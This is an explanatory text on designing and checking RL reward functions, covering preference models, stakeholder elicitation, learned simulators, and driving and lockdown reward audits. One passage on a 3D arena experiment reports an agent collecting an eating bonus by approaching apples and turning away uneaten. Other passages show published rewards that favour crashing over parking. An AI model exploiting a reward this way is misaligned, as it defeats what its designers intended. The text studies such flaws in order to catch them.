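Regret accounts for where the agent starts and ends. Let V(s) be the highest expected return available from situation s onwards. If luck plays no part, the formula is:

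> regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

| | Partial return | Steps left at the end | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | 3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | 7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The regret model puts the difference in regret into the same logistic formula that the Bradley-Terry model uses for returns. Here it predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time.

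When luck plays a part, the formula compares each action with the best one by expected return, so a lucky result doesn't make a bad decision look good. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one in ten million chance of winning $1 million. Buying it has a regret of $1.90 whether or not it wins. Buying a ticket that wins is an excellent choice if judged by partial return.

Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. Rewards fitted with the regret model also led to better policies.

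A list of totals doesn't contain enough information to compute regret. If the health officer reads "40 point-days of illness, 30 strict days", she doesn't know how the epidemic started, what the city did on any day or what else it could have done. She can judge only the result, which suits the method because a reward function should express how good the results are.

The two models still agree on some complete trajectories. If two trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness, V(start) is the same for both and V(end) is zero, so the difference in regret equals the difference in return.

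The lockdown task doesn't meet these conditions, because infections depend partly on luck and events in the city continue after day 192. The health officer may therefore judge the plans on things the totals leave out. She could see a plan with high illness and no restrictions as negligent, and rate it lower for that reason. Or she could assume that a plan with more illness ends in a growing outbreak, and count deaths that the totals don't include. The designer can reduce both problems by telling her that the two plans leave the city in the same condition, and by asking which result she would prefer, regardless of who caused it.

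### Training people and rewording the question

Instructions of this kind can change people's answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught participants the scoring rules of a delivery game and asked them to compare pairs of short routes. They tried to make some participants judge by partial return and others by regret, then compared both groups with people given no such guidance.

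| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showed each route's partial return or regret | 39–43 | significant | significant |
| Taught people to calculate it in the same game | 10 | significant | significant |
| Taught it in one game and asked about another | 10 | significant | none |
| Changed only the question | 9 | small but significant | small, not significant |

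The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage judgement by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to encourage judgement by regret.

Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to judge a route by the points it actually earned and where it ended. The answers showed no significant shift towards that standard, but they did shift significantly towards regret. The groups were small, so neither result is very secure.

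Making answers fit the assumed model usually improved the reward in these experiments, but not always. People who had learned to use partial return in the same game gave answers that led to comparatively poor rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return itself, which doesn't always give enough information to identify the reward. In the grid example, when every step has the same penalty, the partial returns of two equally long clips don't show where the goal is.

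Teaching seems more promising for questions about complete outcomes than for questions about regret, because adding up totals is easier than calculating regret. In the two-game experiment, people who had to learn about regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. A few practice comparisons about something unrelated to lockdowns could show the health officer what the questions mean without suggesting how much illness should matter.

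The participants in these experiments had memorised a scoring rule, so the researchers could check whether an answer followed it. Nobody can check the health officer's answers this way. If her choices change after training, she may be expressing the same preferences more accurately, or the training may have changed what she wants.

### Letting people write the reward

People could write the reward values themselves instead of answering questions. The experts Booth and colleagues studied often did this badly because they rated each situation on its own.

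Non-experts did better than one might expect in *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025). Fifteen people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car delivering a passenger. For each video, they tried to write a reward that would produce the same behaviour by giving points for combinations of facts and actions, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot holds the suitcase. They also tried to describe the goal as a list of facts that should be true at the end.

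The researchers calculated the best behaviour under each reward and compared it with the video. People wrote a correct reward 47% of the time and a correct goal 18% of the time. Most mistakes in the goals came from including temporary facts, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later puts down. When a second group of five saw videos that highlighted when such facts stopped being true, 67% of their rewards and 73% of their goals were correct.

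The participants still found rewards harder to write than goals. In the main study, they took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward and 82 to write a goal, and they rated the mental workload of rewards higher.

About half of the rewards in the main study failed, even though the tasks had only six or seven facts and no randomness, and the participants had a video of the correct behaviour. The health officer has no such video, and she has to decide how much illness justifies a day of lockdown, a judgement these tasks didn't require. Comparisons seem better suited to that decision because she doesn't have to predict how an agent will respond to her numbers. But Rani and colleagues didn't test comparisons, so the study doesn't show how much easier they would be.

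### A language model as the stakeholder

EARS can also use a language model to answer in the stakeholder's place. The stakeholder describes what she wants, and Gemini 3 Pro uses the description to choose between the imagined trajectories in each pair. EARS queries the model three times per pair and takes the majority answer, so 1,000 pairs require 3,000 queries but no human effort beyond writing the description. The resulting rewards usually matched the intended ones better than rewards that a language model wrote directly as code.

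The majority vote reduces random variation. If each of the three answers independently has an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if the model misunderstands the description the same way each time, all three answers will be wrong.

A harder problem is that a description may not determine the answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested descriptions they consider realistic. The one for r2 reads, "Public health is the priority, but not at any cost." It calls for stricter measures if critical cases threaten the healthcare system and looser ones if cases are low, but gives no exchange rate between illness and restrictions.

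Suppose the model has to choose between 10 point-days of illness and 20 strict days. Someone who thinks a point-day is as bad as half a strict day would choose the illness, while someone who thinks it is as bad as five strict days would choose the lockdown. Both could have written that description, but they would rank the open city and the moderate lockdown in opposite orders. The model has to answer anyway, so the final weights partly reflect the trade-off it treats as reasonable.

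The researchers also tested much more detailed descriptions. The one for r2 gives the exchange rates between illness, strict stages and changes of stage. But someone who knows these rates can write down the weights without a model. The model is most useful when the stakeholder has given enough information to determine the answers but can't easily turn it into numbers.

The realistic descriptions may also make the task easier than it would be in practice. A language model wrote them, and all the experiments used Gemini 3, so the model that read "be very hesitant" was probably similar to the one that chose those words. A health officer might mean something different by the phrase.

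Blair and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing a language model's judgements with those of the people it stood in for. Their system, which got 68% right for respectful behaviour, predicted 65% of people's choices in moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own answers predicted 79% of the dilemma choices. But Blair and colleagues' system used GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than current models. A newer model would probably interpret people's explanations better, although it couldn't recover an exchange rate that nobody had mentioned.

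The health officer can check the model by answering 30 of the same questions herself, which takes about 15 minutes. She can start with questions on which the model's three answers differed, since the description may not settle them. She should also answer a few on which the model was unanimous, in case it misunderstood her consistently. Where she and the model disagree, she can add her answer and her reason to the description. She should also answer some questions twice, because her own consistency limits how often the model can be expected to agree with her.

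### When stakeholders disagree

A city has more than one stakeholder. EARS can use one language model to represent a whole group, but any disagreement within the group is then resolved inside the model's answers, and nobody can see whose preferences were overridden.

The 21 people in the study of respectful behaviour disagreed a lot. Their labels scored 0.34 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Together they mentioned 12 features, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. Some people used one feature and others used seven, and only one pair used the same set. Nine people who judged the self-driving car dilemmas agreed more, scoring 0.46.

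Blair and colleagues trained some neural networks on one person's labels and others on everybody's. Each person supplied 30 labels.

| Task | Separate models | One shared model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respectful behaviour | 59% | 48% |
| Car dilemmas, described by numbers | 79% | 77% |
| Car dilemmas, shown as images | 67% | 77% |

For respectful behaviour, the shared model did no better than guessing even though it had 21 times as much data. For the car dilemmas, where people agreed more, sharing data did little harm and helped when the networks learned from images. A reward with three or four weights needs much less data than an image network, so it gains less from combining people's answers.

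Combining people's answers can also hide their disagreement. Suppose 70 people firmly prefer one lockdown plan and 30 firmly prefer the other. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this comparison gives a return difference of about 0.85, the same as it would for a single undecided person who chose the first plan in 70 answers out of 100.

Averaging people's weights has a different problem, which is that the overall scale of a reward function affects the average even though it doesn't affect how the function ranks trajectories. Suppose the health officer thinks one point-day of illness is as bad as four strict days, while a representative of local businesses thinks it is as bad as a quarter of a strict day. Here are three ways to average their weights, with illness listed first and strictness second.

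| Scale | Health officer | Business representative | Average | Strict days per point-day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set both strictness weights to 1 | 4, 1 | 0.25, 1 | 2.125, 1 | 2.1 |
| Set both illness weights to 1 | 1, 0.25 | 1, 4 | 1, 2.125 | 0.47 |
| Make each person's weights add up to 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

The first and third averages rank the moderate lockdown above the open city, and the second ranks it below. Each person's preferences are the same under all three scales. EARS uses the third kind of scale for its final weights, but even that scale depends on the units. If the designer measures illness in tenths of a percentage point, the third average becomes about 1.8 strict days per point-day.

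Multiplying the weights and taking the square root avoids this problem. It gives one strict day per point-day, whatever the scale or units. But if one person gives a feature zero weight, the combined weight is also zero, however much the other person cares about it.

The alternative is to keep a separate reward for each stakeholder. Blair and colleagues argue that this makes it possible to choose openly how to balance competing values, for instance by favouring whoever would otherwise do worst. That rule still requires somebody to choose and justify a common scale for comparing different people's losses.

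Even before anyone makes that choice, the designer can use the separate rewards to find the plans that every stakeholder ranks the same way, and limit the argument to the rest. In the example, both people prefer a plan with less illness and fewer restrictions, but they disagree about whether the moderate lockdown is better than the open city. Averaging their rewards would rank those two plans without showing that they disagree.

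## Using a model of the environment to keep questions realistic

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues draw each total separately, so EARS can give the health officer a question in which half the population is critically ill throughout 192 days at stage 4, a situation no city will ever face. A model of the environment can rule out such questions because all the totals for a trajectory then come from one simulated epidemic. The questioning still involves no policy runs in the real city, but someone has to supply the model.

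### When the dynamics are known

For cars and some other machines, engineers can write the model as equations of motion. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses such equations to generate questions about driving. Each question shows two trajectories of a car among other moving vehicles. Both trajectories must satisfy the equations, so the program can't generate one in which the car stops instantly from motorway speed.

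The method picks the pair of options that it expects to remove the most volume from the set of remaining weights. In simulated driving, it found the right reward faster than methods that chose questions passively or did not compose them, and the researchers also tried it with real people. *Asking Easy Questions* criticised this selection rule, however, so the questions can be realistic and still be bad.

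The setting of a question also affects what the answer can reveal. For example, no pair of trajectories on an empty road can reveal how much a driver minds being close to other cars. *CRED* (2026) therefore designs the environment along with the trajectories. For the lockdown task, this could mean asking about an outbreak in winter, when hospitals are already busy.

### How ReQueST writes its questions

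Most environments don't come with equations. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, learn the model from data instead. Their method, ReQueST, works like this:

1. Train a model on recorded behaviour to predict where trajectories start and what follows each action. The recordings don't need rewards.
2. Use the model to search for hypothetical trajectories that would be informative.
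3. Ask the user to label each step of these trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Fit the reward to the labels, then return to step 2 until the user is satisfied with the reward.
5. Only then deploy an agent, which plans its actions with the model and the reward.

The search in step 2 looks for the trajectory τ that maximises:

> J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the trajectory's likelihood under the model, and λ sets how much weight the search gives that likelihood. With λ = 0, the search can ignore the dynamics. At the other extreme, which the paper writes as λ = ∞, the model computes each situation from the one before, so the trajectory always follows the learned dynamics.

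J measures how well the trajectory serves one of four aims, and the program runs a separate search for each.

| Aim | What the search looks for | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty | Steps that four reward networks label differently | The labels are likely to change the reward |
| High reward | Behaviour that the current reward rates best | It may be bad behaviour that the reward overrates |
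| Low reward | Behaviour that the current reward rates worst | Unsafe steps are rare in ordinary data |
| Novelty | Situations unlike those already labelled | The networks can all be wrong in the same way |

Searching for high reward inside the model can reveal a loophole, which the user can label before any agent exploits it. This provides part of the benefit of the online loop.

The labels contain less information than comparisons would. The designer chooses what each label is worth, and in one experiment a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. ReQueST therefore learns which situations are unsafe, but not how bad they are compared with the good ones. In the lockdown task, that comparison is the main thing the designer wants to know. Reddy and colleagues say comparisons could replace the labels.

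### The navigation and car-racing tests

In the navigation test, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map without entering a trap. It started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, during testing. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that asked for labels on real trajectories from the training corner. Those trajectories rarely came near the trap, so the resulting rewards didn't account for it, and the agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered one.

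The 75% figure is due more to the test setup than to flaws in the other methods. When the agent started from the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes did worse.

The test also provides no evidence that keeping questions realistic helps. The researchers wrote the dynamics by hand and set λ to 0, so the questions didn't have to follow them. Each question was a single jump from the starting corner to any point on the map, although the agent could move only a hundredth of the map's width per step. Questions that followed the dynamics couldn't have reached the trap, and Reddy and colleagues expected the method to fail with them. The method succeeded by asking about impossible moves, much as EARS does.

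Car racing gave the opposite result. The agent saw the track as images, and each question was a 50-step clip that began in a recorded situation. ReQueST worked best with λ = ∞, which constrains the clips to be realistic. With finite λ the clips were less realistic, and Reddy and colleagues note that people can find such clips hard to interpret. Searching for low reward helped most, because the car rarely left the road unless the program made it.

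Realism may therefore matter most when people have to interpret pictures. A list of totals is understandable even if no epidemic could produce it. But all the users in these tests were programs that knew the true reward, so the tests don't show how a person would interpret either kind of question.

### Testing a learned simulator with people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with human data. The agent moved around a 3D arena and collected up to three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors explored for eight hours each to provide data for the environment model. Judging the simulated clips took another ten hours in total. The contractors drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment, instead of labelling steps.

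| | Apples eaten, of 3 | Falls off the edge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer in training than standard learning, all by contractors |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 3 | over 900 in training, at best |
| Random actions | 1 | in about half of test episodes |

ReQueST was much safer to train but worse at the task. For each hour people spent judging, they spent 16 hours exploring to provide data for the model. The agent stopped improving after about 250 curves, so more judgements wouldn't have helped. Training the model also took eight graphics processors about two weeks for each version of the arena.

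The model's mistakes affected the judgements. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. The instructions told contractors to give a score of 0 when they couldn't see what was happening, and to treat a half-visible apple as absent, so a prediction error could lead them to rate a good or dangerous moment as neutral.

The search for high reward also failed to find a loophole. The curves rewarded being near an apple, so the best plan would have been to stand next to one forever. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus for eating, which the agent received when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning away without eating it. The search probably missed this because it followed the gradient of the learned reward, and the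 bonus was a separate rule without a usable gradient. A designer who adds such a rule should include it in the search, even if that requires a slower algorithm.

The experiment also relied on rollouts in one respect, because Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward network's settings based on how well the agent did in the actual arena. They acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible in the real world.

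### Letting the person steer

Two later methods replace ReQueST's labels with comparisons. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) reports that its version needed far fewer interactions with the environment than preference learning without a model.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) introduces the other method, DROPJ, which is designed to avoid ReQueST's repeated searches. Those searches take a lot of computing, and the user has to return for each new round. With DROPJ, the user drives a car in the learned simulator for a few minutes, deliberately making some mistakes. The program cuts the recording into clips, which the user then compares. In tests with real users, DROPJ greatly reduced the computing time and sometimes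 improved the car's driving.

A health officer could steer a simulated epidemic in the same way, trying a late lockdown in one run and an early one in the next. She would know what each plan involved, which she couldn't learn from a list of totals. But she would try only the plans she thought of. DROPJ doesn't search for behaviour that the reward overrates, so it is less likely than ReQueST to find a loophole that nobody thought of.

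DROPJ also asks whether each clip is safe. If only one is, the program treats the preference as stronger than one between two safe clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest a label of 1 for the stronger preference and 0.75 for the weaker one. In the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.75 corresponds to a return difference of log 3, or about 1.1. No finite difference is large enough for a label of 1, so the fit keeps lowering the unsafe clip's return. A label of 0.95 would correspond to a difference of about 2.9.

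The users' answers improved safety in the tests, but the designer picks these numbers and so partly decides how much safety matters relative to speed. In the simplest version, two unsafe clips count as equally bad, even if the car brushes the grass in one and leaves the road entirely in the other. With several hazards, the designer can rank them and give each its own label.

### Data about disasters

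A model trained only on good outcomes has no examples from which to predict bad ones. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including past failures or controlled accidents in the training data, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers. Reddy and colleagues trained their car-racing model on random driving, which could not be done in a real city. They point out that one model can serve many later tasks, so the designer has to collect the unsafe data only once.

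The model may not need to be trained on unsafe states. Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory that contained one, retrained the model and collected new judgements, and the agent was about as safe as before. Contractors had given low scores whenever the agent came near the edge, so it could learn to stay away without any data on falling.

This works only if there are visible signs of danger before a state becomes unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues note that a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its grip. An epidemic gives some warning, because hospitals fill up before they overflow, but by the time they are nearly full, many of next week's patients are already infected. And if the records contain no overflowing hospitals, the model may predict far too few deaths when one overflows.

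How much such an error matters depends on what the question includes. Suppose the model predicts that staying open for six weeks would cause 20 point-days of illness, when the true figure is 40. If the health officer sees only the totals and picks 30 strict days over 20 point-days of illness, her answer is still valid evidence that she considers a point-day worse than 1.5 strict days. The error only makes the question less useful.

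If she sees only the plan "stay open for six weeks", she may rely on her own experience and expect 40 point-days. If she considers a point-day as bad as one strict day, she would then choose the lockdown. The program predicts only 20 point-days, so it would conclude from her choice that she considers a point-day worse than 1.5 strict days, and it would rule out her true weight. Showing her the predicted totals next to the plan, and asking her to assume they are correct when she answers, reduces this risk.

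### Trade-offs that never come up

A model can also reduce the number of questions, because some trade-offs don't affect what the city should do. The four answers in the earlier example showed that a point-day of illness was as bad as somewhere between 0.5 and 2 strict days. That range was too wide to rank the open city and the moderate lockdown, because their order flips at 0.88. Suppose a model shows that the city could also lock down early and briefly.

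| Plan | Point-days of illness | Strict days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open city | 115.2 | 0 |
| Moderate lockdown | 38.4 | 67.9 |
| Short, early lockdown | 40 | 30 |

The short lockdown beats the open city if a point-day is worse than 0.4 strict days, and it beats the moderate lockdown unless a point-day is worse than about 24. It is therefore the best of the three across the whole range, and the designer can stop asking. (Allowing for eight changes of stage, at up to half a strict day each, narrows the limits only to about 0.45 and 21.)

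Some outcomes never have to be traded off against each other. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the next variant is mild and a 10% chance that it is severe, and the city can't influence which one arrives. If it is mild, hospitals won't overflow, and the city can keep schools open by imposing 10 extra strict days on everyone else. If it is severe, schools must close regardless, but 30 extra strict days would keep hospitals from overflowing.

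The city will never have to choose between open schools and working hospitals, so the designer doesn't need to know their relative value. The designer only needs to ask the health officer whether open schools are worth 10 strict days and whether working hospitals are worth 30. If she says yes to both, the best policy is clear even without her exact values, which could be 40 strict days or 100 for either outcome.

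Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, turn this idea into a rule for when to stop. They measure regret for a whole policy instead of a clip:

> regret(policy, reward) = best possible return − return of this policy
>
> maximum regret(policy) = the largest regret under any reward that fits the answers so far
>
> minimax regret = the lowest maximum regret that any policy achieves

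The program recommends the policy with the lowest maximum regret and stops asking questions when that regret is small enough. No remaining reward function could then make another policy better by more than that amount. Finding the best policy for each reward function requires the dynamics, which the method assumes are known.

In the example, suppose the designer initially knows only that each outcome is worth between 0 and 100 strict days. The largest expected losses are:

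| Decision | If the city pays for the outcome | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schools, mild variant | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 90 = 81 |
| Hospitals, severe variant | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0.1 × 70 = 7 |

Accepting extra strict days for both is the safest choice, with a maximum regret of 12 strict days. Choosing at random with the right odds would lower this slightly, but few cities would want to do that. Asking whether open schools are worth 10 strict days reduces the maximum regret to 3, whatever the answer. A designer who can accept an expected loss of 3 strict days could stop there without asking about hospitals.

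To choose a question, Regan and Boutilier multiply each unknown reward's range by how often the recommended policy, or its strongest rival, would encounter it. This favours a question about schools, because mild variants are more common. Their program asks about the middle of the range, so it would first ask whether open schools are worth 50 strict days. A "no" would not settle the decision. Asking about the break-even point of 10 works better here, but in larger problems that point is hard to find and depends on the other unknown rewards.

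In tests on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the method found a policy with no regret after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average, while 67.8% of the initial uncertainty about the rewards remained. In a larger problem, dividing computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the 900 combinations of situation and action.

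The simulated users in these tests made no mistakes. Computing the exact regret became slow as the problems grew, though an approximation was much faster. Regan and Boutilier also asked about each situation and action separately, which would be tedious for a person. They suggested that future versions compare trajectories by counting the relevant events. EARS similarly describes each trajectory by its feature totals.

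A related method can reduce the number of questions when the stakeholder has firm limits instead of trade-offs. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* describes a robot that doesn't know which side effects its user would accept. The robot asks the user questions until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

The designer can safely skip these questions only if the model is right about what is possible. If border controls could affect which variant arrives, the value of open schools relative to working hospitals would matter, because the city would be choosing between the two futures. And if a vaccine later changed what the city could achieve, the designer would have to ask the health officer the skipped questions.

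## Checking the reward before any policy is trained

Once the designer has a full set of weights, she can calculate the return of any trajectory she can describe and compare the result with what people want. This takes minutes and has exposed serious errors in published reward functions.

### Comparing two trajectories

The simplest check is to compare the returns of two trajectories that nearly everyone would rank the same way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. People would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine published reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher return.

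Knox shows how this happens with a toy reward that gives 1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. A car that completes four stretches and then crashes scores 3, while a parked car scores 0. Here are the terms of four of the seven published rewards, with the crash penalty converted into ordinary driving:

| Reward for driving | Penalty for a crash | What the penalty equals |
| --- | --- | --- |
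| 1 per metre of progress, plus smaller terms | at most 0.00002 | 0.02 millimetres of progress |
| Speed in km/h, every 0.1 seconds | 100 for hitting a person or vehicle | a third of a second at 30 km/h |
| At most 4.9 every 0.1 seconds | 10 | 0.2 seconds at the best speed |
| 0.5 per car overtaken, plus a term for speed | 10 | overtaking 20 cars |

A crash also ends the drive, so the car loses the reward for the rest of the route, and an agent that can drive well still has a reason to avoid crashing. The error matters most for an agent that can't drive well, because under these rewards it scores more by driving until it crashes than by staying parked.

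The calculation assumes that the car drives normally until the crash and collects the best plausible reward on the way, so it doesn't require a record of every steering movement. But it does require the full problem specification: the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions that end a trajectory. Only one of the ten papers that the researchers examined most closely described all of these, so the researchers wrote to the papers' authors for the missing details.

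For the lockdown task, suppose that 5% of the population, or 50,000 people in a city of a million, will be critically ill for ten days unless the city spends 60 days at stage 4. Most health officers would surely choose the lockdown. Under r2, the penalty is 5 for the illness and at least 6 for the lockdown, so the illness gets the higher reward. If r2 were a candidate reward instead of a benchmark, this comparison alone would be enough reason for the designer to revise the weights.

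The pairs should also include gambles. A natural reward for progress is the fraction of the route that the car completes. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, and another cancels half of its trips and completes the rest. Both average half a route per trip, so this reward rates them equal. The researchers would much rather use the service that cancels, and they suggest measuring what the drop-off point is worth to the passenger instead.

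Changing one outcome at a time can reveal double counting. If a reward penalises both collisions and repair costs, a dented door is penalised twice. The designer could remove repair costs from the collision penalty so that it covers only harm to people and to other property. Shi and Knox list redundant terms among the faults that still occur when experts design rewards.

The reward may rank a pair correctly in one setting but not in another. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road, so a designer should repeat the comparisons for each setting where she expects to use the reward.

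### How much risk the reward allows

A reward can rank the parked car above the crash and still allow far too many crashes. To find out how many, the designer takes three outcomes: a bad one (A), a middling one that she can have for certain (B) and a good one (C). The indifference point is the probability p of the good outcome at which the gamble and the certain outcome have the same expected return:

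> return(B) = p × return(C) + (1 − p) × return(A)

In the example from the first section, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. If p is the probability that a drive succeeds, driving and parking have the same expected return when 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 5/6. This reward therefore ranks driving above parking as long as fewer than one drive in six ends in a crash.

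"One drive in six" is hard to compare with anything, so *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* converts it into distance:

> km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of successful drives per crash, which is 5 here. The 0.5 is the half-route the car covers before crashing. If the route is 10 km long, the reward allows a crash every 55 km.

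The researchers compared the published rewards with estimates of how far American drivers go between collisions, based on collisions reported to the police. Drivers aged 50 to 60 went the furthest, and those aged 16 and 17 went the shortest distance. The researchers also estimated a figure for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by multiplying the sober teenagers' risk by 37. Since American society lets sober teenagers drive but forbids drunk driving, the risk it accepts should lie between the two teenage figures.

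Even the strictest of the nine rewards would rank driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. Police reports miss many minor collisions, so they somewhat understate how often people crash, but that can't explain a factor of 2,000. One of the nine was for a racing video game, and the researchers say it shouldn't have to meet real safety standards.

The designer can also start from an acceptable crash rate and calculate what return a crash should have. Suppose the stakeholder would accept one crash per 100,000 km, and a typical trip is 10 km. That distance covers 9,999.5 successful trips and one that crashes halfway. If a successful trip returns 10 and parking returns 0, the crash has to return −99,995 instead of −50 for driving at that crash rate to have the same expected return as parking.

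An agent facing such a large penalty may learn never to move, because every early attempt at driving goes badly. The paper suggests avoiding this by starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or by beginning with a small penalty and raising it to the true value during training. The reward that defines the task stays the same in either case.

The learning algorithm can also undo the penalty through clipping, which Knox warns about in his slides. Clipping cuts every reward off at a fixed limit. If the algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision becomes −1, while a reward of 1 for reaching the destination stays at 1. The agent would then earn more reward on average by driving than by staying parked, even if nearly half of its drives ended in a crash.

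The time limit can matter as much as the weights. One of the two rewards that passed the first check, for crossing an intersection, gives −0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across. Suppose a successful crossing takes 5 seconds and a car that doesn't cross waits until time runs out. With a 20-second limit, waiting returns −1, and the reward favours crossing as long as fewer than about one attempt in six ends in a collision. With a 60-second limit, waiting returns −3, and the threshold rises to about one in three. The paper used the 20-second limit for intersections with clear views and the 60-second limit for those with blocked views, so the reward favoured crossing at a higher collision rate where the car could see less.

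In the lockdown task, the certain option could be the moderate lockdown, which returns −10.6 under r2. The gamble is to stay open, which returns −3.8 if 0.2% are critically ill and −19.2 if 1% are. The two options have equal expected return when the probability of the good outcome is 0.56. The designer asks the health officer how likely the good outcome must be for her to stay open. If she says 80%, her answer fits an illness weight of about 22 instead of 10.

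Before changing the weight, the designer should check the health officer's answers about outcomes that involve no chance. If those answers made a point-day of illness about as bad as one strict day, they support a weight of 10, and no single weight fits both sets of answers. She may think that 1% critically ill is much more than five times as bad as 0.2%, in which case the reward needs a feature that grows faster than the number of patients.

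This check works best when the probabilities are moderate. Few people can say whether they would accept a one in 10,000 or a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, so accident statistics are a better starting point for rare events, as in the driving comparison. Another option is to convert the reward into money. If a reward subtracts 1 per minute of delay and 50 for a fatal crash, and passengers would pay 30 cents to save a minute, the implied value of a life is $15. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

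### How far ahead the rewards count

The next check applies if the return includes a discount factor. A factor of 0.99 sounds close to 1, but its effect depends on how long a step lasts. The number of steps after which a reward keeps a tenth of its value is log(0.1) / log(γ), which is 229 for γ = 0.99. Driving simulators often use steps of 0.1 seconds, so a reward 23 seconds away counts for a tenth. Knox recommends working out these times for any new task:

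| Discount factor | Keeps 10% | Keeps 1% | Keeps 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2.2 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| 0.99 | 23 seconds | 46 seconds | 69 seconds |
| 0.999 | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 12 minutes |

With a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1-second step, a crash penalty of 50 shrinks to 0.12 if the crash is a minute away. A bonus of 10 for arriving in two minutes is worth only 0.00006 at the start, so almost any penalty for driving makes it better to stay parked. One of the ten driving papers used a factor of 0.9 with the same step length. This cuts the penalty for a collision 2.2 seconds away by nine-tenths, and a car needs longer than that to stop from motorway speed.

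Each step in the lockdown task is one day, so the same discount factors cover a much longer period. At 0.99, a reward on the last of the 192 days keeps 15% of its value. At 0.9, a reward three weeks away keeps only 11%. Tightening restrictions today to reduce critical illness in three weeks would then have to prevent about nine times as much illness to be justified as it would if the benefit were immediate. The city's policy would therefore look reckless even if every weight in the reward were right.

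Knox distinguishes two discount factors that people often confuse. The task's discount factor helps determine which policies are best. The learning algorithm's discount factor is a setting that engineers often lower to make training more stable. He recommends leaving the task undiscounted if it has a natural end, since people don't discount outcomes exponentially and undiscounted returns are easier to read. Tasks that go on forever usually need some discounting to keep returns finite.

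The algorithm's discount factor is worth checking in the same way, even though it isn't part of the reward. A designer can specify an undiscounted task and then train with a discount factor so low that the agent ignores everything more than a minute ahead.

### Scoring many comparisons at once

Each of these checks can show that a reward is wrong, but none of them measures how wrong it is overall. Knox and MacGlashan (2024) set out ways to detect misalignment and described its common causes. Muslimani and colleagues built on that work because its answer is only yes or no, which doesn't help a designer choose between two imperfect rewards. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) counts how many pairs a person and a reward function put in the same order:

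> TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀) × (P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function rates equal, and Y₀ is the number that only the person rates equal. The formula is called Kendall's tau-b.

The driving example has four options: a successful drive, staying parked, a crash, and a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. They make six pairs. The reward wrongly ranks the gamble above staying parked but gets the other five pairs right. There are no ties, so the TAC is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

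If the crash returned −90, the gamble's expected return would be 0, the same as staying parked. That pair would count as a tie in the reward only, and the TAC would be 5 / √(6 × 5), or 0.91. Any harsher penalty would raise the TAC to 1.

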